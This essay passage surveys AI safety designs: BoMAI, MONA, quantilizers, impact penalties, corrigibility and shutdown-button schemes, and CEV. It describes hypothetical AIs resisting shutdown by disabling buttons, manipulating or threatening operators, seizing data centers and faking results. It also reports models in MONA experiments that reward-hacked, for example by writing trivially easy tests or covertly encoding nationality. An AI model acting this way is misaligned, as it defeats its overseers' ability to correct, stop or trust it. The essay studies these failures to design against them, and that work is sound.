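If any power an AI gains comes too late to be useful to it, we don't have to guess how fast it could gain power. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an AI on this principle in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and called it BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". It learns by reinforcement: it receives numerical rewards and looks for actions that increase them. Normally, a very capable AI that learns this way would have a reason to take over the world and control its own rewards.

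BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for any remaining steps.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. Suppose it persuades the operator to buy it a thousand computers. By the time they arrive, the rewards for that episode are already fixed, so the purchase gains it nothing. For the same reason, BoMAI would have no incentive to take over the world even if it could work out exactly how.

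This argument works only if BoMAI understands its situation, which it has to learn. It considers a huge number of world-models, programs that predict what it will observe and what reward it will get, and plans using the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, mostly when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor does this less and less often and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

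But a dangerous world-model could fit the evidence equally well. In one model, the reward might be the number the operator types, and in another, the number in the computer's memory. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. If BoMAI used the second model, however, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

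To make such models less likely, the design penalizes the memory a world-model uses during an episode. Each model can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less probable at the start. The dangerous models should need more memory because they have to track the outside world as well as the room during an episode.

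The safety theorem assumes that this is always true of sufficiently accurate models. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The theorem concerns "benign" models, in which BoMAI's rewards don't depend on outside events that its actions in the same episode caused. It can be written as:

P(after some episode, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

A severe enough penalty therefore makes it as likely as we want that BoMAI will eventually be unambitious, but the theorem doesn't specify when. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early on that its reward stops when the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They acknowledge that nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. As evidence for the memory assumption, they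 found that successful AI agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which supports the general idea but not the exact claim.

A safe BoMAI might still give bad answers. It has an incentive to convince the operator, but to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. It might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

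BoMAI could print a design for an extrapolator and would have no reason to hide a plan for world domination in it. But the operator would have to reward the design before leaving the room, and so before anyone had built the extrapolator. The operator could spread the work over many episodes, but BoMAI would prepare for a later episode only if the operator rewarded that preparation in the current one.

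### Judging one step at a time

A newer method uses this kind of reward to get long projects out of a short-sighted agent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives credit only for the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

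ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + approval of the first action

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. Suppose an AI seizes a data center on Monday and uses it to finish its work on Friday. Ordinary training could reinforce the seizure because the work went well. Under MONA, the seizure is reinforced only if the overseer thinks on Monday that it is a good idea. An agent trained this way is close to the approval-seeking agents that Christiano defended against Yudkowsky.

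Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA prevents "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in an unwanted way. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments.

In the first test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct test cases, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy test cases and then poor code that passed them. With MONA it earned less training reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

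In the second, the model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to approve it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model's score didn't change, and it was about as high as possible without using nationality.

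The third test is a small version of the deadline calculation. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent can first push one block in front of the camera and then get both blocks into the hole for 2 points. If this takes ten extra steps, the agent loses 0.1 points and gains 1. Agents that optimized over long horizons learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did the job well without cheating.

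The approval has to remain a forecast. In one version of the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to covertly include nationality in its summaries again.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because people can mostly detect and correct cheating by those systems. They still think MONA agents could exceed human ability, since it is easier to judge whether a step is good than to think of a good one. That would help with building an extrapolator, but only where people could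 recognize progress towards a machine that they don't know how to build.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the model could write code that recognizes each test case and returns the expected answer. An agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer about the current step. If it has picked up long-term goals elsewhere in its training, MONA doesn't remove them.

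### The pressure towards longer horizons

Some researchers think that governments should treat long horizons as a danger in themselves. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, made this case in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argued that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal it in sufficiently capable agents. A test that gives such an agent a real chance to escape is dangerous, and one that doesn't may not show what the agent would do. They therefore proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

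Thorstad's objection applies here too, since an agent with an incentive to escape control won't necessarily act on it. But if tests can't settle the matter, it's reasonable to ask developers for other evidence of safety. A rule about horizons would be hard to enforce, because nobody can easily check how far ahead an AI cares about outcomes. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, proposes a criterion that is easier to observe, the sequence of actions an agent takes on its own.

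Meanwhile, developers are working to make agents better at long tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes an open-source agent trained by reinforcement learning in stages, with progressively longer time limits. It substantially outperformed strong rivals on very long tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of telling which of an agent's many actions contributed to the final result. Its method uses hindsight to assign credit, which MONA forbids.

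These results measure how well agents perform, and an agent can work on a long task without having long-term goals, for example by taking one approved step after another, as under MONA. Carlsmith thinks that people who want an AI to make money over the next year will probably end up with one that cares about outcomes at least a year away. But he calls this argument "somewhat hazier" than his others, and it doesn't establish that the AI would care about the distant future. One reader of his essay thought people would want flexible horizons anyway, since an AI with a one-year limit would ignore a chance to make much more money in 13 months. A direct test would check whether agents with more training on long tasks become more willing to give up reward now for a benefit after the task ends.

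## Can an AI be made to do only the task and then stop?

In an old thought experiment, people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The AI finds that it doesn't have enough computing power, so it turns the whole planet into computers. People usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, although LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* names him only as a possible source. The task seems bounded because one valid proof would complete it.

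Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI cares about people but doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that its plan would kill them. He thought a simple check would help, in which the AI spends much more effort predicting the consequences of any action that affects many grams of matter. He also expected such mistakes to become rarer as AIs became smarter, and to show up first as small accidents in the laboratory.

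In the second case, the programmers make the proof the AI's only final goal. They want the proof for a further purpose, which requires somebody to read it, and they wouldn't kill six billion people to get it. An AI given only the goal has no reason to care whether anyone reads the proof or whether people die. Yudkowsky called the mistake "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he thought subtler versions of it were common among people who hoped to control AIs.

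Goertzel's proposal risks the same mistake. He wants a volition extrapolator because it might help people decide their future, but the AI's goal is to build and run it. An AI with only that goal would have no reason to leave anyone alive to study the results.

### An uneventful proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the library by the next day, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Claude helped find the proof without destroying the planet, unlike the AI in a well-known thought experiment that turns Earth into computers to solve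 the same problem.

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) found this encouraging. Snider describes Claude as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. It didn't declare the problem too hard or talk Alpöge into an easier one, and there was no news of it breaking into a mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. Snider adds that he expects security measures would have stopped a break-in, so the absence of such news is only partly evidence about Claude's goals.

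Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but found a lesser new result along the way. It offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, whereas the AI in Minsky's story takes over the planet when the problem turns out to be too hard for its resources.

So an AI can be good enough at mathematics to prove the Riemann hypothesis without behaving like the AI in the story. But the story depends on an AI that wants nothing except the proof, lacks the computing power to find it and can take more. There is no sign that Claude wanted nothing else, and it had enough computing power. A person also steered it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the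 Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length Alpöge's own account, in which he led Claude to the right setting and it then "far outpaced" him.

The proof is therefore weak evidence about an expected utility maximizer, or about any AI that could seize a data center and get away with it. Such an AI may not be far off. Yudkowsky responded that the methods should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström draws a similar conclusion in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), and notes that days before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035. If people can be wrong by nine years about when an AI will be able to do something, they will struggle to set limits that depend on knowing what it can do.

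The Riemann task also had a good place to stop. The people checking the proof used Lean's official checker and several others, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability. They then announced full confidence in the result and congratulated Alpöge. They stopped there because they had other things to do, whereas a maximizer would have kept adding checkers.

### What an extrapolator would consume

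Extrapolating people's volition would take much more computation than finding a proof. Yudkowsky's description includes estimating what a person would want after growing up for another fifty years. For 8 billion people, that is 400 billion person-years of thought. A machine that simulated a million minds at once, each running a thousand times faster than a living brain, would need 400 years to finish.

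An approximation could take far less computation. The same machine could simulate a sample of 10,000 people for fifty years each in about 18 days. But a sample leaves out almost everyone, and the people in it would grow up without most of the people who might have influenced them. If the AI's score rises with accuracy, it would have a reason to continue after those 18 days, and using every computer on Earth would raise its score further.

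Getting the data is another problem. Someone's public writing is weak evidence of what they would think after decades of reflection, so the AI would look for data on how their mind works. If a useful model needs one byte for each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain, that is 100 terabytes per person, or 800 billion terabytes for everyone. Nobody knows how to collect such data from living people, and many would refuse. An AI whose only goal is accuracy has a reason to scan them anyway. It might even prefer to make people simpler so that they are easier to extrapolate. This is a variant of Yudkowsky's old worry that an AI told to satisfy human wants would alter the wants.

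The extrapolator may have to reproduce much of what happens in Fred's brain over fifty years of study to predict what he would believe afterward. If what matters for having experiences is the pattern of processing, a good enough simulation of Fred is a person who can suffer. Bostrom calls harm to such simulated minds "mind crime". Some of the simulated people would presumably have terrible lives, because the extrapolator also has to consider what people learn from misfortune. When the extrapolator finishes its calculation and deletes them, it may be killing them, so they would not want it to stop cleanly.

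In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested giving an AI a cautious test for whether a program is a person. The test could wrongly flag a harmless program as a possible person, but it must never pass a program that is a person. The AI would run only simulations that passed. Such a test could work well for an AI that designs bridges, but it would be much harder to use with an extrapolator, because the most accurate models of people are the most likely to fail it.

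The makers could write a rule for each of these things, capping the computers, forbidding brain scans and requiring the test. But they would have to think of everything in advance, as Mickey would with his cauldron. So researchers have looked for general limits that don't depend on a complete list.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

One general way to limit an AI is to keep its actions close to what people would do anyway. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, published a method of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016), which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, γ, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q under γ. Then it picks one at random, in proportion to γ.

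With q = 0.01, the AI picks from the best 1% of what a person might do. Within that 1%, every action becomes 100 times more likely than it was, and every other action becomes impossible. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

The same limit then holds for the expected cost of any kind of harm, even harm that the designers never thought of:

expected cost with the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary actions

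Suppose that 1 in 1,000,000 ordinary actions would cause a disaster. At q = 0.01, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%, which they might, since plans that ignore side effects often score well. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always takes the highest-scoring action, even if that action is a disaster.

Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps costs this low. A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to hand control to a maximizer, as long as γ assigns that action a low probability.

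Unfortunately, the limit applies to good actions too. Suppose that a person who sat down to design a volition extrapolator would succeed once in a billion attempts. This is what different values of q would allow:

| q | Chance of a disaster, at most | Chance of a working extrapolator, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | no limit | 1 in 1,000 |

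The guarantee no longer holds by the time the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing the job. A quantilizer is good for tasks that people can already do and would like to do somewhat better, but Goertzel's task is well outside that range.

The makers could divide the project into small pieces that a good engineer would have a fair chance of completing. But MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, if a disaster takes three unusual steps, and a person would take each one once in 1,000 times, all three would happen together once in a billion times. If the AI quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.01, each step can become as likely as 1 in 10, and all three together as likely as 1 in 1,000. The overall risk can therefore rise by a factor of a million, even though the probability of each step rises by a factor of at most 100.

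The guarantee also depends on γ. A language model that imitates people could propose 100 actions, from which the best is taken. This obeys the same limit as q = 0.01. But if the model proposes something disastrous once in 10,000 times, where a person would do so once in a million, the risk after selection can reach 1 in 100. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought wrote that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

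### Penalizing impact

A different approach lets the AI search for unusual plans but charges it for changing the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed giving an AI a goal of this form:

score = u − μ × R

Here u is the utility from the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily that impact counts. The baseline for R is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. One way to measure the difference is to describe the world with an enormous list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and compare the expected value of each with and without the AI. The comparison uses expected values because any action will eventually change the weather. If nobody could have predicted the change, the expected air pressure stays the same and the AI incurs no penalty.

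The idea is that almost any catastrophe would disturb many of these facts, so nobody has to describe the catastrophe. For example, an AI that turned the planet into computers would affect the Shanghai stock exchange. The measure could still miss something important, because the simulated people inside an extrapolator might live and die without changing any fact on the list.

A stranger failure comes from using a world without the AI as the baseline. Suppose the AI gains utility for building the volition extrapolator but is penalized for every way in which the world then differs from that baseline. Nobody reads the extrapolator's results in the baseline world, so the AI's best plan may be to build the extrapolator and make sure that nobody ever uses it. Similarly, an AI that cured a patient could lower its penalty by arranging for the patient to die on the date they would have died without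 the AI.

The makers want the extrapolator to have an impact. A convincing answer to what humanity wants could change laws and end governments. If a penalty on the AI's impact covers these effects, the AI will produce a dull report. If the makers exempt them, the penalty won't limit how much the AI can influence the world through the report.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested several ways to get a large effect from low-impact AIs. In one, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Two AIs each supply one coordinate, and each calculates its impact assuming that the other's coordinate will be useless. One correct coordinate alone changes nothing, so neither AI has a reason to withhold its own, and together the coordinates let the laser hit the asteroid. This works well when people already know that the combined result is good. With an extrapolator they would not know this,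 and neither AI's penalty covers their combined effect.

Alexander Turner, whose theorem about keeping options open came up earlier, measured impact by what an agent becomes able to do. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli gave an agent its main task and a set of extra goals that it is not supposed to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal after acting, and how well it could do so after waiting for a step. It pays for any difference, up or down. Leaving out a scaling factor, the rule is:

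score(a) = task reward − λ × Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(wait)|

Suppose there are three extra goals and the agent could achieve each to a value of 5 after waiting. Working on the extrapolator with its own computers changes the values to 5, 6 and 5, a total difference of 1. Seizing a data center changes them to 40, 50 and 45, a total difference of 120. If the task reward is 10 for using its own computers and 12 for seizing the data center, and λ is 0.1, the first plan scores 9.9 and the second scores 0. Nobody had to tell the agent about data centers, because the penalty uses instrumental convergence, and whatever helps with almost any goal also helps with goals that the designers picked at random.

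Randomly chosen goals do work in small tests. On a grid, the agent took a slightly longer route to avoid pushing a box into a corner where it would get stuck. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested the method in SafeLife, a more complex game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a careless agent can wreck them. With one randomly generated extra goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many of the side effects.

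Armstrong found a loophole that a more capable agent could use. The agent builds a second agent that has no penalty, and the second agent keeps the first one's abilities exactly where they would have been if the first had waited. The first agent then incurs almost no penalty while the second does whatever the job requires. Designers could try to count the abilities of both agents, but they would then need a reliable way to tell what counts as an agent built by the first.

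The more immediate problem for Goertzel is that his AI is supposed to make itself smarter. Greater intelligence would help it achieve nearly any goal, so the penalty would be largest for the first thing its makers tell it to do. They could make λ small enough to permit self-improvement, but then the AI may well also accept the penalty for acquiring a data center.

### After the deadline

Suppose the AI completes the task without doing much harm. Its utility is 1 if a working extrapolator exists by noon on Friday and 0 otherwise. That value is fixed at noon, so we might expect the AI to stop then.

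Once the AI has finished its task, nothing in its utility function makes it stop. Every action then has the same expected utility, including switching itself off. In a 2001 footnote, Yudkowsky considered this case and thought the AI would most likely fall idle, act at random, or lock on to subgoals left over from the task. For example, if an AI had spent months acquiring computers for the task, parts of it might keep acquiring them because they had received no signal that the computers were no longer needed. Random behavior could also be dangerous if the AI controls laboratories and power stations by then.

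The AI also has no reason to prepare for Friday afternoon. If it can finish sooner by running a reactor in a way that will wreck it on Saturday, the damage doesn't lower its utility. It may leave helpers running, or lock people out of systems that it no longer needs. Adding a penalty for later damage would prevent some of this, but the AI's utility would then depend on what happens after Friday, so the deadline would no longer limit how far ahead it plans.

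A timer that cuts the power at one minute past noon is more promising. The shutdown doesn't affect the AI's score, which is already fixed by then. A maximizer might still disable the timer in case it goes off early, but a milder agent would probably leave it alone. The timer doesn't help if the AI has copied itself elsewhere or if the project has no fixed end. It also doesn't let people stop the AI sooner if they notice that something is wrong.

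### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design an AI that people could stop at any time. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals give it reasons to resist. It should let its programmers change it or turn it off, without deceiving or manipulating them. It should also repair safety mechanisms that break, or at least report the damage, and make sure that any new systems it builds can be corrected too.

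"Corrigibility" studies a simple case with one button. The AI should maximize a normal utility function, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. Suppose finishing the extrapolator has a utility of 10 and shutting down has a utility of 0. There is a 50% chance that the makers will press the button, and the AI can disable it, which reduces utility by 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and disabling it has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so the AI disables it.

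Making shutdown more attractive doesn't solve this. If the AI values being shut down more than finishing the job, it has a reason to trick or frighten people into pressing the shutdown button. The two values would have to match exactly and keep matching as the AI's prospects changed.

Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's, makes them match automatically. When somebody presses the button, the AI receives a compensation:

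compensation = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

In the example this is 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10, and disabling it is still worth 9. The AI no longer has a reason to give up anything to prevent or cause a press.

But the AI won't give up any utility to keep the button working either. Suppose the wire to the button has corroded, and repairing it would lower the AI's expected utility from 10 to 9. The AI leaves the wire as it is and doesn't mention it. If building a helper without a button takes slightly fewer resources, the AI leaves out the button. Indifference removes the AI's motive to resist, but a corrigible AI is also supposed to help keep the button working.

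Compensation calculated in this way can also reward cheating. Suppose the design has a 60% chance of working, so the AI expects 6. It could rig the button to be pressed whenever the design fails. The design would then work in every case where the button isn't pressed, so E[U_N | no press] would rise to 10, and the compensation would rise with it. The AI would expect 10 overall, although the extrapolator would be no more likely to work than before.

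Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley presents theorems showing that agents whose preferences satisfy some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this means giving up other things they value. If he is right, designers have to give up one of the conditions.

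### An AI that wants to be switched off

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach, proposing an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from it by making shutdown the reward for finishing a task. Goertzel's builder AI would then design the extrapolator in order to be shut down.

Giving the AI the goal of shutting itself down addresses what it does after finishing the task, since it then aims to stop. This goal also gives it less reason to gather power, because a data center is of little use to a system that aims to stop existing. The goal works as a tripwire too. If the AI becomes clever enough to break out of its confinement and reach its own off switch, it shuts itself down, and its makers learn from this that their security wasn't good enough.

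Soares and colleagues had already objected that an AI which wants to be shut down will manipulate people into doing it. The quickest way to persuade them could be to do or threaten something terrible. Goldstein and Robinson think the proposal can survive this objection. It helps that people can meet the demand immediately and easily, which is rarely true of blackmail. But the makers would have to shut the AI down, and a company that had spent billions on it might be reluctant.

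The makers could also restart the AI, so if it wants to stay off forever, it has a reason to prevent that beforehand, and killing everyone would be a thorough way to do so. To avoid this, its goal would have to concern only the present run. The AI also gets its reward as soon as people believe that the extrapolator is finished, so it has a reason to build a convincing fake unless they can tell the difference.

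### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would still prefer doing more work to doing less within a 5-day run or within a 100-day run, but it wouldn't prefer any 100-day run to any 5-day run, or the reverse.

Having no preference between two options differs from finding them equally good. If two holidays are exactly equally good to you, an extra $10 for choosing one should make you prefer it. If you have no preference between a beach and a mountain, you may still have none after somebody offers you $10 to choose the beach. Thornley wants agents that lack a preference in this second way. Utility indifference has to balance two numbers exactly, whereas a missing preference persists through small changes to the value of either option.

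The builder's options might look like this, with each number showing how much work it gets done:

| | If the run lasts 5 days | If the run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 100 |
| Spend a day disabling it | 4 | 99 |

Suppose the chance of an early shutdown is 50% if the AI leaves the button alone and 10% if it disables it. A maximizer expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 52.5 from leaving it alone and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 99 = 89.5 from disabling it, so it disables the button. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Disabling the button makes the result worse by 1 in both a short run and a long run, and the higher chance of a long run doesn't count in favor of disabling it, so the agent leaves the button alone and does the work.

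In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tried to train such agents. Each agent moved around a small grid, collecting coins until a shutdown ended the run. It could make the run longer by pressing a button that delayed the shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to choose the longer run when it offered more coins. The new reward function gave less reward each time the agent chose a length it had already chosen in the same series of runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an agent that chose the long run three times in a row would receive 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for equally good collecting, so it would get more reward by mixing the lengths. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs more or less at random, and to collect coins effectively in both.

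These were very simple agents on small grids, and choosing lengths at random is only indirect evidence that an agent lacks a preference. An agent might also learn to choose randomly in training but still prefer certain lengths in other settings. Thornley argues that an AI trained this way is unlikely to quit halfway through a job, because quitting early, like resisting shutdown, usually takes some effort, and the agent won't spend effort just to change how long it runs.

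His rule doesn't settle what happens if the agent loses nothing by disabling the button. Neither row of the table is then worse, so the agent might do either. The agent also has no special reason to repair a broken button, so its makers would have to reward it separately for maintenance.

The rule also doesn't restrain the AI during a run of a given length. In a 100-day run, the builder is still trying to make the best extrapolator it can in 100 days. If taking over other people's computers would improve the result, the builder has as much reason to do so as before, until somebody presses the button.

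## Is building a volition extrapolator easy to specify?

Goertzel thought a volition extrapolator would be easy to specify, and the basic idea fits in a sentence: work out what people would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky set a stricter standard. He thought the first version had to be "well-defined in an engineering sense" and work well enough to answer extremely complex questions. Programmers didn't have to get the procedure exactly right, because people could ask the first version what better version they wanted. His example of the potted plant showed that calling a program a "volition extrapolator" doesn't make it one, so the name alone doesn't tell an AI which program to write.

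### What a builder has to define

The builder has to decide whose minds to extrapolate. Yudkowsky chose everyone alive at the time, about six billion people in 2004. Goertzel also started with the human race and left AIs out of the first extrapolation. But it isn't clear how to handle a newborn baby, who has few wishes to start from. The baby's wishes at fifty would depend heavily on its upbringing, which the builder would have to choose.

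"Knew more" is easy to apply when Fred lacks a single fact, such as which box holds the diamond. If he has to learn a lot, the builder must choose the order in which he learns it, because hearing one argument may change how he judges the next. For "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. He extends the phrase, "arbitrarily" as he puts it, to cover thinking smarter with more neurons. But there are many ways to add neurons to a brain, and the resulting people may want different things.

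CEV also depends on the people we wish we were. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This seems right, but the same rule would remove Fred's pity if he were ashamed of it and wished he were harder. Yudkowsky would ask Fred which of his desires he wants the extrapolation to include, but the builder still has to decide whether to ask the present Fred or a changed one.

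Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolator to account for how people influence each other, so it has to predict how billions of people would talk, argue and bring up children. It might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Yudkowsky thought social interaction was probably intractable to predict, though no more so than one person's volition. A simulated society could also reflect its builder's mistakes. If the builder wrongly believes that harsh punishment makes children honest and builds that into the simulation, the simulated people will see plenty of evidence that it does.

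Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the volition is | You have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far it contradicts itself | You wouldn't want the banana if you got it, but you'd complain if you didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain to you now | You would agree at once, or only after years of education, or never understand it at all |

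He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant. They have no units, but the design depends on their values. For example, if spread and muddle are too high, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing, so someone has to set the threshold.

Finally, the builder has to combine everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote. He thought that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Suppose that we multiply each group's share by the strength of its preference and by how clear the preference is:

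majority: 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30

minority: 10 × 4 × 1 = 40

The minority wins, but if we rate the strength of its preference at 2 instead of 4, its score falls to 20 and it loses. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so this one is only an illustration, but any formula of this kind has to compare how strongly different people want things. Their choices don't provide a common scale for this. Doubling all of Fred's utilities wouldn't change his choices, so they can't show that he wants something twice as much as Susie does.

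Yudkowsky also thought it should be easier to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this didn't justify making people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably did justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Within two days he had changed his mind about whether the first version needed such rules, because they might make it too hard for people to replace a bad design. He added that, for all he knew, he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005, the year Goertzel suggested having an AI build an extrapolator.

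### Several wise humanities

Even if the builder settles all of this, the extrapolated people may still disagree. Goertzel discussed this case at the start of his message. He supposed that superhumanly intelligent minds tend to end up in one of a few stable states, or "attractors", which we can think of as value systems, and that the attractor a person reaches depends fairly sensitively on their environment. He didn't know whether either assumption was true, but he pointed out that nobody knew they were false.

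Imagine three value systems, A, B and C, and two kinds of environment that people might grow up in. The first two rows of this table show where people end up in each environment, and the rest show the averages for different weightings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| City life | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Village life | 10% | 42% | 48% |
| Average, cities weighted 80% | **42%** | 32.4% | 25.6% |
| Average, equal weights | 30% | **36%** | 34% |
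| Average, cities weighted 10% | 14% | 40.8% | **45.2%** |

Any of the three can come first, depending on how much weight the builder gives each environment. Nothing about the people themselves determines the right weights. Goertzel said he wasn't at all comfortable choosing the most common attractor as a way to start the next phase of the universe's development.

He also considered dividing the universe's resources among the value systems in proportion to their probabilities. With equal weights, A would get 30%, B 36% and C 34%. But people who hold A, B or C might all object to living in a divided universe. Or your own value system might favor the division while the others oppose it, and yours might have a probability of only 3.2%.

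Yudkowsky's AI would act where the value systems agree and leave other options open until people decide. If people who held A, B and C would all reject a paperclip universe, the AI can rule it out without choosing one of the three value systems. Goertzel's machine has an easier job because it doesn't have to act. It could print all three value systems, what they have in common and how often people reach each one. Those frequencies would still depend on the builder's weights, though readers might take them for facts about humanity.

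Goertzel's series of extrapolators also changes these weights. As he noted, it covers only futures in which people build extrapolators and study the results, and these may be a small fraction of all possible futures. Living people take part in the process, but that doesn't show that the people in these futures end up with better values.

The builder might not need a single correct answer. If life would be good under A, B or C, then even choosing one at random would be far better than a universe of paperclips. This is a good reply if the three differ about as much as decent countries do, but it is less comforting if people who hold C would regard ordinary life under A as an atrocity.

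### What behavior can't tell us

An extrapolator also has to know what Fred wants now before it can work out what he would want later. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone isn't enough to determine what someone wants, even if we know what they would do in every situation.

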